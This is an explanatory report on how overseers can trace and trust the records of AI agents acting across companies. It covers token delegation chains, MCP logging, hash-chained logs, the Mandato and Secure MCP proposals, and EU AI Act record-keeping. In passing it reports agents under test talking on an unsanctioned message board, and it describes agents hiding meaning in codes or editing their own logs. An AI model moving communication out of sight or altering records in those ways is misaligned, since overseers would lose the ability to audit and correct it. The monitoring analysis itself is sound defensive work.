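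Mishra and Sharad compared three ways of grouping events into jobs. The trace-only method groups events by trace identifier, or by session or task identifier where there is no trace identifier. The time-window method groups events that happen within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes of each other, whichever window works best. The hybrid method combines traces and sessions with time windows, users, agents and tools. They call the hybrid method the strongest baseline and say it approximates current practice in security monitoring.

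The table gives their results. Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the records, so 1 is ideal. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method found. The fifth percentile, in brackets, shows how the method did on the hardest cases.

| Pattern of work | Ambiguity, trace only | Ambiguity, time window | Ambiguity, hybrid | Recall, trace only | Recall, time window | Recall, hybrid |
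|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel tasks | 1 | 169 | 1,543 | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Cooperating agents | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Repeated attempts | 1 | 130 | 1,107 | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

An auditor who treats each trace as one job could do very well or very badly, depending on how the agents happen to work. In the parallel tasks, the median delegation was spread over 35 causally unconnected groups of events, and grouping by trace found only 6 per cent of its events. With repeated attempts, the median was 55 groups, and grouping by trace found 4 per cent. The cooperating agents happened to produce one connected trace for each delegation, and there grouping by trace found all the events in the median delegation.

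The other figures are harder to interpret. In their discussion, Mishra and Sharad attribute the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace-only method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid, but their results table lists both under the time-window method. If the table is right, the hybrid found every event even in the hardest cases. That could still be a poor result, because a method that put all of a user's actions into one job would also have perfect recall. They don't report precision, the share of events in a group that belong there, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an auditor would blame the wrong delegation. They also define ambiguity only in terms of the records, which are the same for all three methods, so the ambiguity figures should match, but they differ enormously.

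CIM scores 1 on both measures "by construction", as Mishra and Sharad say, because the gateway has already recorded the answer. The score covers only calls that pass through the gateway. In the synthetic test, each call had an 80 per cent chance of passing through it, so the score excludes roughly a fifth of the calls. The test also assumed a 5 per cent rate of bypass events. The correct answers used for scoring came from the gateway too.

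Mishra and Sharad also ran the three patterns with real tool calls in a small deployment, assuming 95 per cent coverage and a 1 per cent bypass rate. This produced about 70,000 events. CIM increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes and added less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95 per cent of calls. Typical searches ran at about the same speed with CIM but took 1 to 3 steps to write instead of 6 to 14. Mishra and Sharad counted these steps themselves and didn't time any analysts.

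Mishra and Sharad both work for Splunk, which is part of Cisco, and both companies sell monitoring products. This doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to want an independent test on real company logs before relying on the figures, especially since the settings were chosen to expose the older methods' weaknesses.

### What an access token can carry

The software in the pump order already sends some evidence of authority with most requests, as access tokens. An authorisation server issues these tokens. Many are JWTs, which are sets of named claims that the server normally signs. The `sub` claim identifies whose authority the token represents, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept it.

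*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a January 2020 standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to exchange one token for another. The purchasing agent could send the company's authorisation server a subject token for the manager and an actor token for itself. The server checks both and can return a new token for the stock tool, with the manager in `sub` and the agent in a claim called `act`. The stock server can then read from the token that the agent made the call on the manager's behalf.

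The agent could also send only the manager's token. The recipient then can't distinguish the agent from the manager, which Jones and colleagues call impersonation. The stock server's log would show that the manager had checked the stock personally. Impersonation is simpler for older software that supports only human users, but it hides the agent's involvement, which is the fact an overseer is most likely to need. Even when the agent sends both tokens, the authorisation server decides whether to name both parties in the new token.

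When authority passes through several agents, the server can nest one `act` claim inside another, with the current actor in the outermost claim and the earliest in the innermost. A service that receives the token must base its access decisions only on the main claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only", so an auditor can use them but the service can't refuse a request because of them.

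These claims identify the parties but not the particular instruction. If the manager orders pumps and valves through the same agent on the same day, the tokens for both jobs can contain the same `sub` and `act`. Mishra and Sharad's problem therefore remains unless something else in the token or the log distinguishes the two orders. The token's `scope` lists what the token permits, but usually in broad terms such as `orders:create`, which would cover an order for 400 pumps as well as one for 40.

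A token may also outlast the permission behind it. The standard does not tightly link the original token to the new one, and whether cancelling one cancels the other depends on the deployment. If the manager withdraws the order, an agent further along the delegation chain may still hold a valid token.

### MCP's rule against passing tokens on

A tool often needs a second system to do its work. The supplier's pricing tool, for instance, might read a cost database. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), an MCP server must not forward the token it received from the client. The server needs a separate token from the second system's authorisation server.

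*Security Best Practices* (2025), an earlier edition of the Model Context Protocol's guidance, gives record-keeping as one reason not to let clients call an MCP server with tokens that another service issued. The server might not be able to tell those clients apart, and they could also get around limits and monitoring that depend on each token being meant for one service.

The rule can also reduce what an overseer sees. *Token passthrough violates MCP specification*, an issue about software that turns existing web services into MCP tools, points out that forwarding the token lets the service behind the tool identify the actual user and apply that user's permissions. With a separate token, the cost database may record only that the pricing tool requested a figure.

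Token exchange could preserve both facts, because the new token can name the user and the tool. However, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) doesn't list RFC 8693 among the standards MCP builds on, and the same issue says that most web services don't support delegation. Developers often use a fixed key instead. *MCPs identity crisis* (peteski22, 2025) found this arrangement in the official MCP servers for Grafana, GitHub and Stripe, although that was under an earlier revision of the protocol. Grafana's server used a service account, so Grafana's log would presumably show the same account whoever made the request. GitHub's used a personal token, which identifies a person but not the agent.

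Many MCP connections don't use this token system. Authorisation is optional in MCP, and tools that run over stdio should take their credentials from the environment, meaning settings on the user's machine. The stock tool could then use a stored password and receive calls that carry no evidence of the manager's permission.

Where a client does use tokens, one clarification in the July 2026 revision may make them less informative. If a server refuses a call because the token's scope is too narrow, the client should request a new token that combines the old permissions with the additional ones. Agentic AI Foundation presents this as support for long tasks that need more privileges partway through, and it keeps the agent from losing access it already had. But by the end of the day the token may permit everything the agent has needed since morning, so it is weak evidence of what the manager allowed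 for the pumps.

*SMCP* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a secured version of MCP that links every operation to a context that records identity, delegation and risk. The protocol itself would then carry the missing information. However, the design depends on a shared registry of trusted people, agents and tools, which would be much easier to set up inside one company than among a buyer, a supplier and a freight company that have never dealt with each other.

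### The freight company's token

If token exchange worked all the way along the pump order, the supplier's agent could present this token to the freight company's agent:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.freight.example",
  "aud": "https://agent.freight.example",
  "sub": "manager@buyer.example",
  "scope": "delivery:book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://agent.supplier.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://agent.buyer.example"
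    }
  }
}
```

Read from the inside out, the chain shows that the purchasing agent acted first, then the supplier's agent, both for the manager. The `iss` claim shows that the freight company's own authorisation server issued the token. The freight company's agent isn't in the chain because it hasn't yet called anyone else.

To get this far, the supplier's authorisation server would have to trust a token from the buyer's server and copy the identities of the manager and the purchasing agent into a new token. The freight company's server would then have to do the same with the supplier's token. Jones and colleagues leave these trust arrangements outside their standard. The buyer and the supplier could agree on them in a contract, but the buyer and the freight company have no contract. The freight company probably doesn't recognise `manager@buyer.example` and has no way to check that the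 address belongs to anyone.

It is much more likely that the supplier has an account with the freight company, and that its agent presents something like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.freight.example",
  "aud": "https://agent.freight.example",
  "sub": "supplier-account-88",
  "scope": "delivery:book"
}
```

The chain may stop one step earlier if the purchasing agent logs in to the supplier with the buying company's account. The supplier's records then identify the company but not the manager, so only the buyer can connect the quote to the manager.

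The shorter token is arguably more accurate for the freight booking, because the supplier hired the freight company on its own account and the manager never gave anyone permission to book a lorry. An auditor needs a link between two delegations, one from the manager to the purchasing agent and one from the supplier to its own agent. A single chain that attributes both to the manager would misstate who was responsible. CIM's parent field could record the link between the two delegations, but its identifiers are only as reliable as the gateway's check on who gave the instruction, and the supplier's gateway cannot directly check the buyer's manager.

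### Proposals at the IETF

Several engineers have proposed extensions to OAuth at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth's standards. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chain for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Addepalli (2026) objects that existing standards treat earlier actors as informational and give no cryptographic proof of the delegation path. The April version (IETF, 2026) lists systems built on MCP and A2A among those that need a standard way to preserve that path.

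The June version, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), keeps the existing meaning of `act` and adds rules for extending the chain at each exchange. The first server creates an identifier, `acti`, which stays the same throughout the workflow. If all three companies in the pump order recorded it, an auditor with access to their logs could find the quote and the freight booking with one search. But the identifier belongs to one run of a workflow, so a standing instruction to keep 40 pumps in stock would apparently produce a new identifier each time the agent acted on it.

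The companies must also choose how much of the chain each recipient sees. The token can disclose every actor, a selection of them or only the current one. This partly resolves the conflict over opaque execution, because the supplier could hide the buyer's name from the freight company and still preserve the common identifier. But a recipient that bases its decisions on the whole chain would need fuller disclosure. For example, a freight company that refuses to carry goods for certain buyers can't apply that rule if it sees only the supplier.

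A separate choice is what evidence supports the chain. In what Prasad and colleagues call the declared profiles, everyone relies on the authorisation server's assertion that the chain is correct. In the verified profiles, each actor also signs a proof of its own step, and the token carries a running commitment that ties the steps together. This would make it harder for the supplier to deny that its agent took part. An optional acknowledgment lets the freight company sign that it accepted responsibility for the job. These proofs are useful later only if someone keeps them. They show who took part in a step, but not whether the order was for 40 pumps or 400.

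The chain also doesn't show all the branches of a job. If the purchasing agent asks three suppliers for quotes, each supplier receives a token with its own chain of actors. Prasad and colleagues leave auditors to join the branches, and their draft provides no way to discover the other branches from any one of them.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that OAuth systems represent delegated actors inconsistently. The draft separates three identities that existing systems can blur together. `client_id` identifies the registered software, `act.sub` identifies the actor, and `sub` identifies the party whose authority the actor uses. Another field classifies the kind of entity involved. Clearer labels would help an auditor even where nobody adopts signed chains, since one of the first things to establish about a disputed order is whether a person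 or an agent placed it.

All of these are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months at most unless someone renews or replaces them. McGuinness's April version expires on 1 November 2026 and the June actor-chain draft on 17 December. Even if one becomes a standard, it will help with the pump order only if all three companies' authorisation servers support it. Until then, the buyer could get some of the benefit through a contract that requires the supplier to record order number PO-118 beside every job it subcontracts.

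## Can an overseer trust the records?

If a contract requires the supplier to record order number PO-118 beside every job it subcontracts, the supplier will probably have records to produce in a dispute, but the buyer still has to decide whether to believe them.

### Four ways a record can fail

A record of an agent's action may never have been made, may have been false from the start, or may have been altered later. It may also be accurate but not show what the action meant. Protocol rules help with some of these failures much more than others.

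| Failure | In the pump order | What a protocol rule can do |
|---|---|---|
| No record | The agent orders ten extra pumps and no program logs it | Require a log, or a signed receipt from the other party |
| False record | The stock server reports 12 pumps when the warehouse has 9 | Establish who made the statement |
| Altered record | After a complaint, someone changes 40 to 400 | Require a log format that exposes changes |
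| Hidden meaning | Two agents use the delivery date as a code for a price | Very little |

A rule that requires a log is hard to enforce, because other companies' software can't detect a breach. A rule that requires the receiver to return a signed receipt is easier to enforce, because the sender's software can detect that none has arrived. But both rules cover only traffic that uses the protocol, so the records omit anything agents send by another route. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes AI agents under test that communicated on a shared, unsanctioned message board in July 2026.

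A protocol can require software to check that two copies of a fact match, as Model Context Protocol (MCP) does with the tool's name, but it can't verify that the fact is true, such as how many pumps are in a warehouse. A log can also repeat a false claim from its source. Tool definitions may include annotations that describe how a tool behaves, and MCP requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. If a monitoring system logs a tool as harmless because of its annotation, that log entry is only as reliable as the server's author.

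The meaning of a message can be hidden from an auditor without any bad intent. An MCP tool may return only a link to a document, so a log of the result could contain the address of a price list that the supplier has since replaced. A call that adds pumps to a shopping basket may identify the basket only by an ID such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and in the Model Context Protocol's example retention policy, baskets expire after 24 hours of inactivity. Full content capture would preserve both messages but still leave an auditor unable to interpret them. Codes meant to hide meaning are harder to deal with, because each message looks like ordinary business.

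### Recording at the host, the server or a gateway

| Recording point | What it sees | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The manager's instruction, the model's output, and the requests and results | The deployer | What servers and other agents do with a request |
| Server | Each request that arrives and the steps taken to answer it | The server's operator | The instruction behind the request, and the agent's calls to other servers |
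| Gateway | Requests and results that pass through it, including calls it refuses | Usually the deployer | Local tools, traffic on other routes, and most of the model's output |

The host is part of the system under supervision. If the purchasing agent can edit files on the machine that holds its log, a compromised agent could edit the log too. A gateway on a separate machine avoids this problem if the agent cannot access that machine.

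A gateway can also record attempts that never reached a server and so don't appear in the server's records. Kubernetes' *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for how gateways should structure their traces, gives the example of an agent that tries to delete a customer's data. The gateway refuses because the user's role doesn't allow deletion, and it records the deciding rule in its trace. If no rule permitted the call, the trace should show that the gateway refused by default.

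In another of the proposal's examples, a gateway blocks an email containing a social security number and a card number. The spans record which kinds of personal data the gateway found and in which field, but not the numbers themselves. For repeated attempts, the proposal suggests identifying a prompt by its hash, a short code computed from the text. An engineer can then tell whether two attempts used the same prompt. But nobody can recover the text from the hash, so an auditor can read the prompt only if someone kept it.

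A gateway may record less than its position allows. IBM's *OpenTelemetry Integration* describes the tracing in ContextForge, an MCP gateway. An operator has to switch it on, and it then exports tool names and identifiers, timings and error types, but not arguments. The trace can also include the user's email address, so it could link the manager to an order but not show the quantity.

ContextForge's traces can also have gaps. The gateway queues finished spans before sending them to a monitoring system, and the sample configuration limits the queue to 2,048 spans. IBM advises busy sites to raise the limit to prevent drops, which implies that the gateway can lose spans during a burst of activity. The missing spans would come from the agent's busiest moments, which are often the ones worth examining.

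Speed can also conflict with tracing. ContextForge can reuse its connections to MCP servers, which IBM says cuts delay by a factor of 10 to 20. The headers on a reused connection stay fixed, so a trace identifier placed there would attach later, unrelated requests to the first request's trace. To avoid this, ContextForge sends no trace context on reused connections, so the server's spans don't join the trace. IBM recommends turning reuse off where end-to-end tracing matters. The July 2026 revision of MCP may resolve this conflict, since software can put trace context in the `_meta` block of each message, but IBM's page still describes the older handshake.

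Recording at both the host and the gateway protects the deployer against faults in either one. It does less to convince anyone else, because the same company controls both records.

### When two records disagree

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts the supplier's quote, and 400 pumps arrive in Leeds. Each company produces its record of the acceptance:

| | Buyer's gateway | Supplier's log |
|---|---|---|
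| Message | `msg-94` | `msg-94` |
| Time | 14:02:10 | 14:02:11 |
| Text | "We accept. Please supply 40 P40 pumps." | "We accept. Please supply 400 P40 pumps." |

The shared identifier marks both entries as records of the same message, and a second's difference between two companies' clocks is normal. Neither entry shows which quantity is right. Someone at the supplier may have changed the supplier's log to cover a mistake, or someone at the buyer may have changed the buyer's log to escape a bill. It is also possible that a program on one side stored the wrong text.

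The buyer could add its host's record, which also shows 40, but the supplier would reasonably reply that the buyer controls that record too. The freight company's record would be more persuasive. If it shows that the supplier reserved space for four pallets shortly after the order, that fits 40 pumps much better than 400. The freight company has no obvious reason to favour the buyer, although it wants to keep the supplier as a customer.

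Digital signatures would settle more of the dispute. Ordinary web encryption protects a message in transit but leaves neither party with proof to show an auditor. If the purchasing agent signed its acceptance with a private key, the supplier could prove an order for 400 pumps only by producing a message with that number and a valid signature. The buyer also needs a receipt in which the supplier signs a hash of what it received. Without one, the buyer can prove that it wrote a message for 40 pumps but not that this version reached the supplier.

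A2A defines a signature only for Agent Cards, which does not help settle this dispute. A protocol could require signed orders, and the rule would be enforceable because the receiving program can reject an unsigned message immediately. But the signature would not show that the manager wanted the quantity in the message, since an agent that misread "40" as "400" would still produce a valid signature.

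### A hash chain with three entries

A signature protects a single message, but software can protect a whole log against later changes by linking its entries in a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short code of fixed length, and the same text always gives the same code. Each entry's code is computed from the entry and the previous code, so changing one entry affects every code after it.

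Real hash functions are too complicated to compute by hand, but a toy rule shows the principle. The rule multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

| Entry | Working | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The stock check found 12 pumps | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 012 |
| 2. The agent ordered 40 pumps | 7 × 12 + 40 = 124 | 124 |
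| 3. The supplier promised delivery on 30 October | 7 × 124 + 30 = 898 | 898 |

Now suppose someone changes the order to 400.

1. An auditor recomputes entry 2 and gets 7 × 12 + 400 = 484. The stored hash is 124, so the change is visible.
2. The forger therefore replaces the stored 124 with 484. But entry 3 now gives 7 × 484 + 30 = 3418, or 418, and its stored hash is 898.
3. The forger replaces 898 with 418. Every hash in the log now matches its entry.

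A chain held only by the company that wrote it therefore proves very little, because that company can recompute everything after the change. It becomes useful when someone outside the company is given a copy of a hash to keep, which is called anchoring. If the buyer gave 898 to an auditor on the day of the order, the auditor can tell that something has changed because the forged log ends in 418. The same check exposes a deletion, since without entry 2 the delivery entry gives 7 × 12 + 30 = 114.

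Under the toy rule, a forger could change the number in entry 3 to 510 and keep the same hash, because 7 × 484 + 510 = 3898, which again ends in 898. Real logs avoid this weakness by using functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find a substitute that gives the same hash.

If the hash function is sound and a hash has been anchored, the chain proves that nobody has altered, removed or reordered the entries it covers since the anchoring. It doesn't prove that the entries were true or that the record is complete. If the warehouse had 9 pumps when the stock server reported 12, the chain preserves the incorrect 12. If the agent placed a second order and no program logged it, the chain shows no gap, because the next entry follows from the last one recorded. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, since the program that logs them also assigns the numbers.

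### Mandato

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes combining a chain of this kind with control over what an agent may do, using a proxy between the agent and its MCP servers. Before the agent starts, a person or company signs a mandate that lists which tools the agent may use, with which arguments, under what conditions and until when.

For the pump order, the manager's mandate might let the agent order up to 50 pumps by itself and up to 100 if the manager confirms. The proxy would forward an order for 40, hold an order for 80 until the manager answers, and refuse an order for 400. The proxy applies fixed rules and uses no language model, so an auditor can repeat the decision later. An agent may delegate part of its mandate to another agent, but it can't widen the permissions or remove the need for confirmation.

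The proxy records every decision, including refusals. Each record holds the time, the call, the version of the mandate that applied, the outcome and the result of each rule it checked. In a slightly simplified form of Racioppi's notation, the chain is:

```
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

*H* is the hash function, *h_(i-1)* is the previous hash, *r_i* is the new record without its own hash, and the two bars mean that the software joins the previous hash and the record before hashing. At intervals, the proxy computes a single hash over a batch of records and gets a signed timestamp for it from an outside service. The timestamped hash is the anchor that the three-entry log lacked until the auditor received 898.

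The log can store sensitive arguments as hashes. The company can later disclose the original value, and an auditor can check it against the hash. This is a sensible answer to the privacy problem of content capture, but the software has to mix a secret random value into each hash. Otherwise, anyone with the log could recover a quantity between 1 and 1,000 by hashing every number in that range and looking for a match.

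Mandates address some weaknesses of access tokens. A mandate can limit the quantity of an order, which a broad scope such as `orders:create` can't do. A manager can withdraw a mandate, and the proxy blocks calls if its list of withdrawn mandates is too old. If the manager later approves a refused order, the proxy adds a new record and keeps the record of the refusal.

Racioppi's argument that the log is complete by design is less convincing. It depends on every tool call passing through the proxy and on the servers accepting connections only from the proxy. The manufacturing company could configure its own stock server this way, but it would have to persuade an outside vendor to do the same. An agent that can run commands or open web pages may also have ways to act that don't involve MCP. Racioppi also says that the servers need no modification, which is hard to reconcile with requiring them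 to refuse all other connections.

Racioppi concedes in his account of the threats that the operator could suppress records before anchoring them, although he also says that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator. If the proxy anchors once an hour, the operator has up to an hour to delete an entry and recompute the chain. A shorter interval reduces that time, but it doesn't help if the operator changes the proxy so that it never writes the record. His other suggestion, having a second party sign as well, seems better because the operator would then need that party's cooperation.

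Racioppi excludes from the design's scope secret signals inside permitted calls and actions that satisfy every rule but are still a bad idea.

Mandato is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no measurements, but he sets out tests that the system could fail. One target is a proxy delay of at most 5 per cent of a typical tool call's duration in 95 per cent of automatic decisions. Another is a log record for every call the servers receive, even when the proxy crashes and restarts. He also plans to time an independent check of a million records.

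Some of the design may need to change before those tests, because it can tie a mandate to an MCP session and uses MCP's task feature to hold calls awaiting confirmation. MCP's July 2026 revision removed sessions and moved tasks into an optional extension, according to Model Context Protocol. The model also covers only one authority at a time, so it doesn't yet specify how to combine mandates from the buyer, the supplier and the freight company.

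### Secure MCP

Secure MCP, proposed by Hou and colleagues in February 2026, would build logging of authentication, policy decisions, tool calls and responses into the protocol. An entry would identify the user, the agent and the chain of delegation between them, and include the tool, the decision, a summary of the result and a signature.

A tool's description can also set requirements for the record. In one example, the description of a tool that reports sales figures requires summaries of the inputs and the result, details of the caller, and retention for at least 365 days. Ordinary MCP has no equivalent. With such a description, a deployer could see before the first call how much the tool's operator promises to keep, but the caller can't verify that the operator keeps it.

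The tool's operator signs each response and includes an `auditRef`, a reference to its own log entry. This would help in a dispute between a buyer and a supplier. If the supplier offered ordering as a Secure MCP tool and the buyer kept the signed response, the supplier couldn't later deny having sent it. The buyer could also ask for the exact log entry it refers to. If the supplier claimed to have no such entry, the signed `auditRef` would be evidence against that claim.

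Records like those in Hou and colleagues' examples would not settle a dispute over whether the order was for 40 pumps or 400. The sample response and log entry contain the result but not the inputs, and the sample request has no signature. The supplier would therefore have no signed statement of the quantity from the buyer, and the buyer would have one from the supplier only if the result happened to repeat the quantity. A signature covering both the request and the response would fix this fairly easily.

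Signatures on separate log entries give weaker protection than Hou and colleagues claim. The paper calls the log tamper-evident and says it guarantees non-repudiation for every action, meaning that nobody can later deny what they did. The signatures expose an edit by someone without the key, but the tool's operator has the key and can sign a replacement. Deleting a whole entry leaves the other signatures valid. The paper describes no hash linking one entry to the next and no outside anchor, so the buyer's saved responses would be the main protection against a dishonest supplier.

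The paper reports no measurements, and reference implementations are still only planned for the near term. It offers a worked example and a table that matches known attacks to parts of the design. These show what each part is for, but not whether the attacks fail, how much delay the checks add or how large the logs become. Mandato gives stronger protection against later changes to the records, and Secure MCP gives the other party better evidence, but neither has yet been shown to work at scale.

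### Five protocols compared on audit

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether existing protocols provide records of this quality. They rated five protocols as Supported, Partial or Absent on six aspects of governance, based on what each specification contained in June 2026. One aspect was audit, which they define as "tamper-evident event logs enabling deterministic reconstruction of the decision process".

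| Protocol | Code for audit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Partial | Sessions keep connection state, and tool calls return structured responses with metadata |
| A2A | Absent | The Traceability extension adds identifiers but no tamper-evident log |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Absent | Message histories exist but are not tamper-evident |
| Agent Network Protocol | Absent | Developers may log messages, but the protocol defines nothing for audit |
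| ERC-8004 | Partial | Blockchain transactions are tamper-evident, but the protocol defines no way to replay decisions |

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a blockchain whose many participants each keep a copy of the same hash-chained log. The standard's registries record agents' identities, feedback on the agents and checks of their work. They could preserve the buyer's rating of the supplier's agent, but not the messages in which the two agreed on 40 pumps.

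Kang and Diponegoro's comparison contains some factual errors. They refer to "MCP v1.1", but MCP identifies its revisions by date. They also give the date 2025-11-25, which identifies the right revision, but their reference list names the June 2025 revision as the latest. They say Google contributed A2A to the Linux Foundation in 2026, but it did so in June 2025. Neither error changes the comparison's codes for audit.

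MCP's rating of Partial is less well supported. Its sessions recorded nothing for an auditor, and they were optional even before the July 2026 revision removed them. The only other basis for the rating is structured responses with metadata, which A2A also has in its tasks, states and timestamps. The Agent Communication Protocol's message histories seem at least as useful to an auditor as MCP's session state, yet that protocol was rated Absent.

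Kang and Diponegoro also overlook a better reason for MCP's score. Its revision of 5 November 2024 already advised that clients SHOULD log tool usage (Model Context Protocol). If such advice earns a Partial, A2A should get one too, because its specification recommends audit trails for sensitive operations. Their account of A2A's Traceability extension is also incomplete, because Google's sample returns a log of the agent's steps.

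A consistent coder could therefore score both MCP and A2A as Partial under a generous reading or Absent under a strict one. Absent fits the definition better, because neither specification defines a log that exposes later changes. Scoring MCP as Absent on audit would lower its total from 1 point out of 12 to 0. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that a Partial score involves judgment. Their broader finding that none of the five fully supports audit doesn't depend on these choices, and it still holds for MCP after the July 2026 revision.

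## What do laws and official standards require to be recorded?

None of the five protocols defines a full audit log, but the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to keep logs. This legal category covers AI, such as software that screens job applicants, whose mistakes could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages.

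### What the AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. The logs must capture events that help identify risks from the system or substantial modifications to it, help its provider monitor it after sale, and help its deployer monitor it in use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* page.

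Article 12 lists specific events only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These systems must record at least when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. For every other system, the provider has to work out which events serve the three purposes.

Engineers and researchers disagree about how much recording that requires. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests using an inference log to serve all three purposes. The log records each time the model produces an output, along with facts about that output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors are not enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or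 failed human oversight. For example, an agent might reject an applicant when the recruiter thought it was only making suggestions, and an ordinary log would show the rejection but not the misunderstanding.

This account describes well what an investigator would want, but it is doubtful as a reading of the law. Article 12 calls for traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", which leaves some room for the argument. However, the legislators required logs to name the people who verify a result only for biometric identification, and they could have done the same for hiring. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) propose a chain of records with minimum fields at each stage and an entry for every handoff between agents, but Article 12 doesn't prescribe that either.

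Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26, described on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Each must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

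The words "under their control" limit which agent logs a company has to keep. An employer that runs a screening agent on its own servers probably controls most of the logs. If a software company runs the agent as a web service, that company probably controls most of them instead. If the agent asks another firm's agent for a background check over A2A, the other firm's logs are normally under neither the employer's nor the software company's control, so neither has to keep them.

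Article 26's rule on keeping logs covers those the system has generated, but doesn't require the deployer to switch recording on. Other provisions mostly close this small gap. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes the rule that a system's instructions must, where relevant, describe how deployers can collect, store and interpret its logs. Deployers must follow those instructions and monitor the system. What gets recorded therefore depends heavily on the provider's instructions, especially if its tracing software leaves content capture off by default.

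### When the duties begin

The logging duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them but left the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26 unchanged. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of their role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. The Omnibus attributes the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities.

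If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Developers of agents may replace the model or add tools every few months, so how long an agent stays exempt depends on which changes count as significant. If a new model counts, few agents will stay exempt for long.

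### Would the purchasing agent be high-risk?

An agent that orders pumps for a factory probably isn't high-risk. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of high-risk fields, and the agent's work falls under none of them. The agent is also unlikely to qualify through the product rules, because under the Omnibus, AI used only for automation, convenience or efficient service isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Software that controlled pumps in a public water supply would be much more likely to qualify.

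The other two agents could be harder to classify. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes allocating work based on people's behaviour or personal traits. If the freight company's agent chooses a driver by comparing drivers' past conduct, it may be high-risk even though the purchasing agent that triggered its work is not. The list also covers assessing the creditworthiness of individuals, but not of companies. The supplier's agent could therefore check the manufacturing company's credit without becoming high-risk, but it might become high-risk if it ran the same check on a customer who trades under her own name.

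Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the Commission has drafted guidelines on how to classify systems. These should help with borderline cases but don't change the law.

The delivery address, Leeds, is outside the EU, so the Act would cover a British manufacturer only in some circumstances, for instance if it put the agent into service at an EU factory or if people used the agent's output in the EU.

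### Who would keep the other companies' logs?

If all three agents were high-risk and the Act applied to all three companies, each company would be the deployer of its own agent and would have to keep the logs it controlled. A company that had built its own agent would also be its provider. Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't require any of the companies to keep a log of the whole order, record a common identifier or pass logs along the delegation chain.

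Article 25 could help a little. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with any third party that supplies AI, tools, services or components used in that system. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. A company that sells a screening agent could use this to obtain records from a firm whose background-check agent is part of the product. The European Union strengthened the rule in the Omnibus by allowing fines for breaches.

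This is the closest the Act comes to a right to see inside another agent's opaque execution, but it has large limits. The agreement is with the provider, so an employer that only uses the screening agent can't rely on it. The rule also exempts third parties that offer tools to the public under a free and open-source licence, which covers many MCP servers. It also works poorly for agents that find each other through Agent Cards while they work, because nobody will have signed an agreement with a firm that the agent has just discovered.

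A regulator has somewhat better access than a customer. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the authority supervising AI systems for records held under the Act, and that authority can request them from the provider or deployer. A labour regulator investigating whether agents treated applicants of different ages alike would have a legal route to the logs, which neither MCP nor A2A offers. But the logs may not be enough to tell, because Article 12 doesn't explicitly require them to include applicants' ages or the text that the agents read about them.

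### Data protection law pulls the other way

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has largely kept in its own law, limits what a company may do with the personal data in its agents' logs, whether or not the agents are high-risk.

Two of its principles limit logging. Data minimisation means a company should hold only the personal data necessary for its purpose, and storage limitation means it should not keep that data in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. A deployer that records every prompt in case it becomes useful will struggle to comply with both, because possible use in a future investigation could justify keeping almost anything indefinitely.

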